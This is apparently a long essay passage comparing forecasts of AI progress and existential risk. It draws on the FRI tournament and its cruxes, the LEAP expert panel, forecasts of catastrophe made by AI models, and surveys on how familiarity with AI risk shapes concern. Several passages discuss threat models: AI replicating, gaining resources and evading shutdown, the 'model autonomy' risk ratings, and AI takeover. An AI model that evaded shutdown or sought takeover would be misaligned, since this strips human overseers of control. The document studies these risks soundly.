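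The climate results are another reason for caution, because both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on. That would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for carbon capture, even if they had no special insight into either.

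### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' predictions with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had expected the slowest progress. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though not by much. Things they said would happen in six months mostly took between six and 18 months.

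| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd, well above the average forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
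| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But he had given many of his own figures in advance to a panel that FRI runs, and he counts his own early forecasts among those that were too slow. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

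One of Todd's explanations is that early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 64% after two and a half years. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects another two percentage points every six months will predict 12%. Todd also found it hard to tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

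People who worry about AI did quite well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people who had answered a survey about the coming year. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better and cheaper than people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The group was also very close on a test of machine-learning research. It underestimated progress on cybersecurity and computer use, and slightly overestimated progress on fixing bugs in real software.

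They did worse at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The low poll result matters for the argument about guardrails, because a public that isn't worried about AI may put little pressure on politicians to control it.

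The survey can't show that worried people forecast better than skeptics, since it had no comparable group of skeptics. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People can also agree on next year's test scores and disagree about how much test scores matter. Epoch AI gives the example of two researchers who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive mainly for this reason.

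Scott Alexander, who had doubted that the tournament's superforecasters absorbed the case for worrying about AI, now considers AI an exception to the usual rules of forecasting. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize) before the end of the year, and AI had solved one by September. Some experts he spoke to denied that AI was a special case.

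### What faster progress implies about extinction

The two groups disagree about what very capable AI would do as well as about how fast AI was improving, and these results would settle only the dispute about speed. If people who forecast the next few years well also had good judgment about the rest of the century, the most accurate participants should have tended towards one side. FRI divided the tournament's participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their forecasts for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

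That finding is weaker than it sounds because the scores cover all 38 questions. A participant who understands AI very well could still score poorly on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, which would dilute any real link between foresight about AI and worry about it. Comparing scores on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but there are so few of them that the result would mostly reflect luck.

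Even if one gives the AI results full weight, they can't change an estimate of extinction risk very much. Someone who began by trusting superforecasters and AI experts equally would average their medians for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, and get about 1.7%. If the four results led this person to trust the experts three times as much as the superforecasters, the average would rise to 2.3%. With 65 times as much trust, it would be just under 3%, and it can't go above the experts' own median. The calculation also assumes that people who are good at predicting test scores are equally good at predicting extinction, which nobody has shown. And FRI recruited the collaboration's concerned group separately, so the tournament scores provide little evidence for that group's median of 20%.

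Fast progress could be reassuring in some ways. More capable AI might help researchers make AI safe, and rapid improvement might alarm governments into acting sooner. Stella, the concerned participant who would have been less worried after explosive growth, reasoned similarly. But fast progress also leaves less time for safety research, testing and regulation, which strengthens most of the concerned group's arguments.

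The speed of AI progress is relevant to the dispute because several skeptics based their low forecasts on the expectation that it would be slow. Rosenberg and colleagues quote James, who told Stella that his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question covered the next few centuries. He thought it would take longer to build an AI as capable as people, then some time for it to become misaligned, and then a long time for it to try to kill everyone. If the first stage ends several decades early, the other two have several more decades before 2100, so by his own reasoning James's forecast should go up.

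Other skeptics made similar claims. Hank doubted that progress on current models would lead to general intelligence. Ash reasoned that any technology in wide use by 2030 should already have had a consumer market in 2023, so he ruled out wide use of robots that could do human-level tasks by then. Similar reasoning would have ruled out language models, whose consumer market developed within a few months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But robots may take longer to build and sell than software.

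It is harder to say how far a skeptic's forecast should rise. The tournament's superforecasters thought extinction a few times more likely when FRI asked them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, but their estimates stayed well below those of the AI experts. The skeptics in the collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so they can accept that they were wrong about how fast AI would progress and still keep most of their reasons for doubting that it would kill everyone. Those reasons would be harder to keep if they had also been wrong about how slowly people would adopt it. The evidence on adoption is mixed so far. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than forecasters expected, but the wider economy looks much as they predicted.

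More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. Other questions cover the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy made up of software and information services. These should test the skeptics' views on adoption better than more benchmark scores would. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much the 2030 results should change a forecast for 2100.

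### Five cruxes in December 2026

Several cruxes from the 2023 collaboration have already had a first test, although their deadlines are three or four years away. The table compares five of them with events so far and gives each group's median forecast from 2023. "Not met" means only that the event hasn't happened yet.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
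| AI solves the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium problem | 10% | 20% | Met |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | Unclear |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Unclear |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Unclear |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | Not met |

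#### Novel mathematics

FRI asked whether an AI system would be "responsible for" a solution, which it defined as people prompting an AI to identify the key pieces. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would judge. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem about the equations that describe moving fluids. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list.

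Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A skeptic could question whether his share of the credit rules the proof out under FRI's wording, but FRI's definition allows for a person writing the prompts, so the proof should count.

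Few people expected this event. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind, and he himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Both groups in the collaboration did fairly well by comparison, and the skeptics did better because they gave the event twice the probability that the concerned group did. But the result does almost nothing to settle their disagreement, because in 2023 each group's median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was the same as its final median overall. Some participants may react more strongly to the event itself than they did to a one-line description of it.

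#### Bug-free code

This question is very strict because it allows no bugs at all, and "reliably" means that the AI must pass again and again. A programmer who makes an average of one mistake in every 1,000 lines has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of writing 10,000 lines without a mistake. With one mistake in every 100,000 lines, the chance is 90%. An AI could write most of the world's software and still fail this test.

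The Riemann proof is 1,700 times the required length and the checking programs found no invalid step, but a single proof doesn't show that AI can do the same for an ordinary program whenever someone asks. Williams thinks the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written, so AI must have produced most of it. A proof checker rejects mistakes as they occur, so the author can keep trying until a step passes. Most software has no such checker, and nobody has written down exactly what it should do in every situation. Both groups expected a yes by 2030, which again would have left the skeptics' median unchanged.

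#### Forecasting skill

In FRI's question, an AI and a team of ten superforecasters would answer the same 100 questions. Half would be about subjects with a long statistical record, such as the price of oil, and half about subjects without one, such as a close small-town mayoral election. The AI would have to beat the team's median forecast.

The nearest thing to this test is ForecastBench, which superforecasters still led in late 2025. The best general AI model was 0.017 points behind them on the Brier score, after improving by 0.015 in a year. At that rate it would catch up in a little over 13 months, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* predicted parity in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI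 systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which are more like the mayoral election than the price of oil.

Parity would not be enough, because the crux requires AI to be more accurate. FRI also cannot compare the newest AI systems with superforecasters directly, because it last collected superforecasters' forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024 and the newest systems have not answered any of the same questions. It has to adjust statistically for how hard each set of questions was, and it accepts that this adjustment gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems have been compared with individual superforecasters who worked largely alone in July 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment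 sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection applies directly to the crux, which compares AI with a team.

Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives each entrant the current market price on market questions, so an entrant can do well by copying it. By 11 August 2026, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and if all of them were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would look significantly better by luck at the usual 5% threshold. After correcting for this, Dominus found that none had clearly beaten the price, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If neither can be told apart from the price, their ranking on these questions is poor evidence about which has better judgment.

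Open contests provide more recent comparisons between AI and people. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in August AI systems took five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. He works with a company that builds such systems. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete with the best people. He likens these contests to exhibition matches, and thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) estimated in July that top professional forecasters were still slightly ahead and that AI would catch up in about six months. By November he thought AI equalled or beat the best people on ordinary questions. FRI planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the autumn of 2026, which would be much closer to the test in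 the crux.

AI forecasters can't yet replace human ones in the dispute about existential risk by 2100, because the method of cruxes depends on conditional forecasts. In FRI's tests about a year before Alexander's article, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

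#### Replication, resources and shutdown

FRI expected this crux to narrow the gap most, and it is the hardest of the five to judge. METR or a similar project would have to find that leading models can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown, so signs of only one of these abilities in an artificial test would not be enough. If projects disagreed, a panel would determine the majority view among them.

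There has been some movement in this direction. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 OpenAI's rating of the risk from "model autonomy", a category that includes avoiding shutdown and self-improvement, rose from low to medium on a four-step scale. The worried forecasters in its survey had given this a 65% chance. But this is one company's rating of a broad category, and a model could be rated medium without having all three abilities. It is also unclear whether a company's own safety team would count as a similar project, a decision FRI left to a panel.

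The lack of such a finding gives the concerned group little reason yet to feel reassured, because models are improving so quickly that their failure on a test in 2026 is weak evidence of how they will perform in 2029.

#### The five alignment researchers

Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers in the question, seems to be moving in the opposite direction. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia.

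A takeover isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe under FRI's definition, but it would still be surprising if Christiano had halved his estimate. Nate Soares, another of the five, is even less likely to halve his, since he co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If neither does so by 2030, the question can resolve yes only if the other three all halve theirs.

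## Later panels and surveys: whether the split holds in larger samples

The collaboration had 11 people on each side, and about 30 specialists supplied the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI, so either result could reflect who happened to take part. FRI has since recruited a panel more than ten times the size of the tournament's AI group, and other researchers have surveyed several hundred more people. In these larger samples, experts and superforecasters mostly agree about how fast AI will progress, and the typical expert seems much less worried than the concerned group was.

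### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

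Each survey has five or six questions. The median time spent on it was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for members of the public. FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. Members don't debate in teams as the tournament's participants did, so LEAP can measure whether the groups differ but can't test whether debate would reduce their disagreement.

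FRI chose experts whom policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited authors and staff at companies that build leading models. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the original list but 28% of those who answered, under a broad definition that includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. FRI gives their answers less weight, reducing their share to 12%. Murphy and colleagues found that this weighting made no meaningful difference to the results. But the first three surveys were about AI progress, science and adoption, and ties to the movement could matter more for the later questions about mass death.

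Superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than experts, and the four kinds of expert barely differed. The public expected less progress than the experts. The median expert thought that by 2030 AI would score 75% on FrontierMath and assist with 18% of American working hours, while the public's medians were 50% and 10%. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

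AI has already passed the experts' median forecast for FrontierMath, since Todd reports a score of 94% by September 2026. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%. OpenAI released its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

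Agreement about the pace of progress fits the tournament's results. The two groups' dates for advanced AI were only 14 years apart, but their forecasts of its effects differed much more. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that experts disagree about the economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagree about when it will arrive.

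### What the panel expects from AI disasters

FRI asked the panel about major risks in its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. The table gives the experts' median probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe. The top row comes from FRI's later post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

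| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the median expert thought a catastrophe five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. In the tournament's follow-up survey, both groups also thought extinction a few times more likely if AGI arrived by 2070. Even if progress were rapid, most of these forecasters would still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

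The tournament used the same 10% threshold, and its AI experts' median for 2100 was 12%. The drop to 5% in LEAP doesn't show that experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026, because the two figures come from different kinds of experts. FRI gives equal weight to LEAP's four kinds of expert, so economists and policy specialists account for half of the LEAP figure, whereas the tournament's 12% came from AI specialists alone. Tournament participants also spent months on their forecasts and read one another's arguments. And a forecast for 2030 covered eight years in the tournament but less than five in LEAP. To measure a change of opinion, FRI would have to ask the same people the same question again. It has begun to do this on other subjects. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first repeated question, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

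It is even less safe to compare LEAP with the collaboration, which asked about existential catastrophe, but a LEAP expert's catastrophe forecast still limits how high their extinction forecast can be. Almost any event that wiped out humanity would also kill more than 10% of people within five years, so a consistent forecaster should think extinction no more likely than a catastrophe. If the median LEAP expert gives a catastrophe 5%, that person's figure for extinction can hardly be above 5%, which is a quarter of the concerned group's 20%. The catastrophe forecast sets no lower limit, so the same expert might put extinction at 4% or at the skeptics' 0.12%.

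The panel's superforecasters thought a smaller AI disaster was more likely than its experts did. FRI asked about an AI-driven event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Similarly, several of the collaboration's skeptics wrote that they expected AI to do serious harm but doubted that it would kill everyone. But we can infer very little about an event that kills 800 million people from agreement about one that kills 50, because the two differ so much in scale.

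Experts and superforecasters also gave the same answer, 50%, when FRI asked whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In the collaboration, the groups had differed most about an American testing requirement, at 80% and 10%. The two questions differ, and by 2026 everyone had seen more of how governments behave. Still, the earlier gap may have had more to do with those 22 people than with a general difference between experts and forecasters.

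Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Many skeptics in the collaboration had also put more weight on misery and surveillance than on extinction. Forecasters also see large benefits in this scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth survey, mentions a ten-year jump in life expectancy.

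### An anonymous exchange among 272 experts

In late 2025, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues ran a larger but less direct exchange of views, which they reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see how others reasoned, and then revise their own. The study had three rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

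The results sound far more alarming than LEAP's. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of risk had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. With pragmatic precautions, the number fell to five. The median LEAP expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance.

Most of this difference probably comes from the definition of catastrophe, and the same person could honestly give both answers. In the Delphi study, an outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. LEAP's threshold is about 800 times as many deaths, and fraud or cybercrime could plausibly cause the financial losses without killing anyone. A forecaster may also think the assumption "if nobody acts" is false.

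People can change their minds more easily without losing face when they are anonymous, and the collaboration's video calls did not allow anonymity. But the researchers did not pair skeptics with worried experts or ask them to find the source of their disagreement. Their method is better suited to ranking risks than to explaining why one person says 20% and another says 0.12%.

### Risk forecasts from AI models

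In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began publishing AI models' forecasts of catastrophe in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*. FRI uses four of the highest-scoring models on an index that combines many benchmarks, with no more than one from each model family. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (FRI, 2026). FRI repeats the exercise weekly and publishes the median.

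The table gives the medians from 10 September 2026 for an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, next to the LEAP experts' answers to similar questions.

| | Within a year | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: models | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI: LEAP experts | | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause: models | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any cause: LEAP experts | | | 4.2% | 10% |

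The models put the risk higher than the experts did at every date for which both gave figures. Their estimates also imply that the risk would grow quickly. If it is 0.01% in the first year and 0.47% by the end of 2030, it averages about 0.14% a year over the remaining three and a third years, 14 times the first-year figure.

For 2050, the lowest forecast was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median, which is the average of the middle two forecasts, was 6%, so both of those were between 4.5% and 7.5%, and only Opus 5 was far from the others. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the four models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all of them were probably trained on much of the same text. They can also look up published estimates. Their 12.3% for 2100 is almost identical to the 12% from the tournament's AI experts, and it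 is hard to know whether the models reached that figure independently or repeated what people had already said.

The Forecasting Research Institute argues that these forecasts deserve some trust because the best models have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. However, ForecastBench uses a different kind of question. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as economic statistics, share prices and armed conflicts. The human baseline is also narrow. The paper *ForecastBench* (2024) reports that 39 superforecasters each answered 20 questions over nine days, and that each question received eight answers on average.

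ForecastBench would also barely register a large error about a rare event. If the true frequency is *p* and a model says *f*, the model's average Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by

(*f* − *p*)²

If a model assigns a 0.5% probability to events that happen 0.05% of the time, its forecasts are ten times too high, but the penalty is only (0.005 − 0.0005)², or about 0.00002. The gap between the best general model and the superforecasters in late 2025 was 0.017, more than 800 times as large. So a model could match superforecasters on the test while making errors of this size about every rare disaster.

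For AIRO's conditional forecasts, FRI asks each model how the risk would change if the top benchmark index score in six months reached the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast. Under this assumption, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. A further problem is that only one index score will occur, so nobody will be able to check what the risk would have been with a different one. In FRI's earlier tests, AI models did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

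The weekly forecasts will show how estimates respond to news, which a survey every few years can't do, but a change could also come from FRI replacing an old model with a new one. The models' figure for 2100 is almost six times the 2.13% that the tournament's superforecasters gave in 2022, which weakens the idea that skill at ordinary forecasting leads to a low estimate of AI risk. AIRO doesn't test the tournament's or the collaboration's findings about persuasion, since the models don't debate anyone.

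### Where opposing arguments part ways

The collaboration took months to find out what divided its participants. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to do something similar in *Why They Disagree* without involving the people who disagree. They used AI models to analyse the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme with many guests from AI research and industry. The models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

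The researchers found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk among the guests' statements and compared them in pairs. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for AI's effect on human relationships.

The models then looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else. The table compares each premise type's share of these disagreements with the share expected if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it.

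| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, are a typical pair. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could make other systems' failures recoverable. LeCun also pointed out that people have found countermeasures to new technologies before, but Yampolskiy thought this history was no guide to a disaster that leaves no second chance. James, Kim and Riley argued about much the same things in the collaboration.

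Koçak and colleagues say that the collaboration, like their own study, found that moral conflict isn't the main cause of these disputes. The two results agree, but neither study was a demanding test. FRI asked its participants for probabilities, which directed the discussion towards what would happen and away from what would be good. The podcast's guests were talking to a technically minded host and a large audience, and people may offer causal arguments in public for positions they hold for other reasons. The researchers also used models to fill in premises that speakers left unstated, including 42.5% of all the value premises, and these additions are only guesses.

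Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but extracting an argument is easier than deciding exactly where two arguments conflict. The models compared more than 9,000 pairs, all drawn from fewer than 200 conclusions by guests on one programme. The researchers allowed for the repeated use of the same conclusions when they calculated their margins of error.

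They also found that, across all subjects in the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on only slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. This small difference is relevant to the skeptics' complaint that the case for worry depends on long chains of reasoning.

Koçak and colleagues hope that disagreements over forecasts will shrink as evidence accumulates. The collaboration gives less reason for optimism, because the best question its participants could find would close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair by 2030. People who disagree only about facts may still have to wait most of a century to learn the relevant ones.

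### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

If skeptics are unworried only because they haven't heard the arguments for worry, explaining those arguments should change their minds. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, about 10% of those he contacted. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and about ten were safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then said how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

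Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The pattern was clearer for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves. Among those who knew the idea, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

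The causation could also run the other way, since someone who already fears advanced AI has reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary. The safety researchers are an extreme case, because most of them came from a fellowship for people who had chosen to work on the subject, and the same fellowship funded the survey. The correlation for instrumental convergence was also weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Many people reached a worried conclusion without the vocabulary, as 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

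Field also ran a small experiment that could have helped separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the passages had any effect. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading also does little to make someone familiar with a subject.

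The collaboration gave skeptics much more exposure to the arguments for concern. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project and read the material that worried experts recommended, but their final median estimate of the risk was still 0.12%. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why busy machine-learning researchers dismiss the danger, but it can't be the main reason these skeptics did.

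### Do well-informed people move less?

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded.

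The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. How much people moved depended on how much they said they had already known. (The table leaves out one person who had known nothing.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
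| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

This supports the idea that participants in the tournament and the collaboration changed their estimates little partly because they had already heard so much. The four groups started with similar estimates, so the better-informed people had about as much room to raise theirs as the others did.

The evidence has serious weaknesses, though. Kestin moderated the event and Soares spoke at it, and they had no comparison group that answered twice without attending. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some people may have felt they were supposed to be more worried by the end. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard a persuasive new argument might decide afterward that they had known very little, which would produce part of the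 pattern in the table.

In Field's survey, people more familiar with AI risk were more worried about it, but the Harvard audience showed no such link before the event. Everyone there was interested enough to come, and people who knew little and weren't worried would mostly have stayed at home. Their absence could hide a link that exists in the wider population, so the result doesn't clearly support the view that worry leads people to learn about AI risk.

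The collaboration's forecasts can be roughly compared with Harvard's by sorting them into Harvard's seven ranges. All 11 skeptics would have stayed below 5%. Four or five of the concerned participants would have moved to a lower range, depending on how a forecast of exactly 20% is treated. That is about a fifth of the 22 participants, close to the quarter of Harvard's well-read attendees who changed their answer and the two in ten among its self-described experts. The hour-long Harvard event and the eight-week collaboration seem to have moved well-informed people to a different range about equally often, though the samples are so small that the match could easily be a coincidence.
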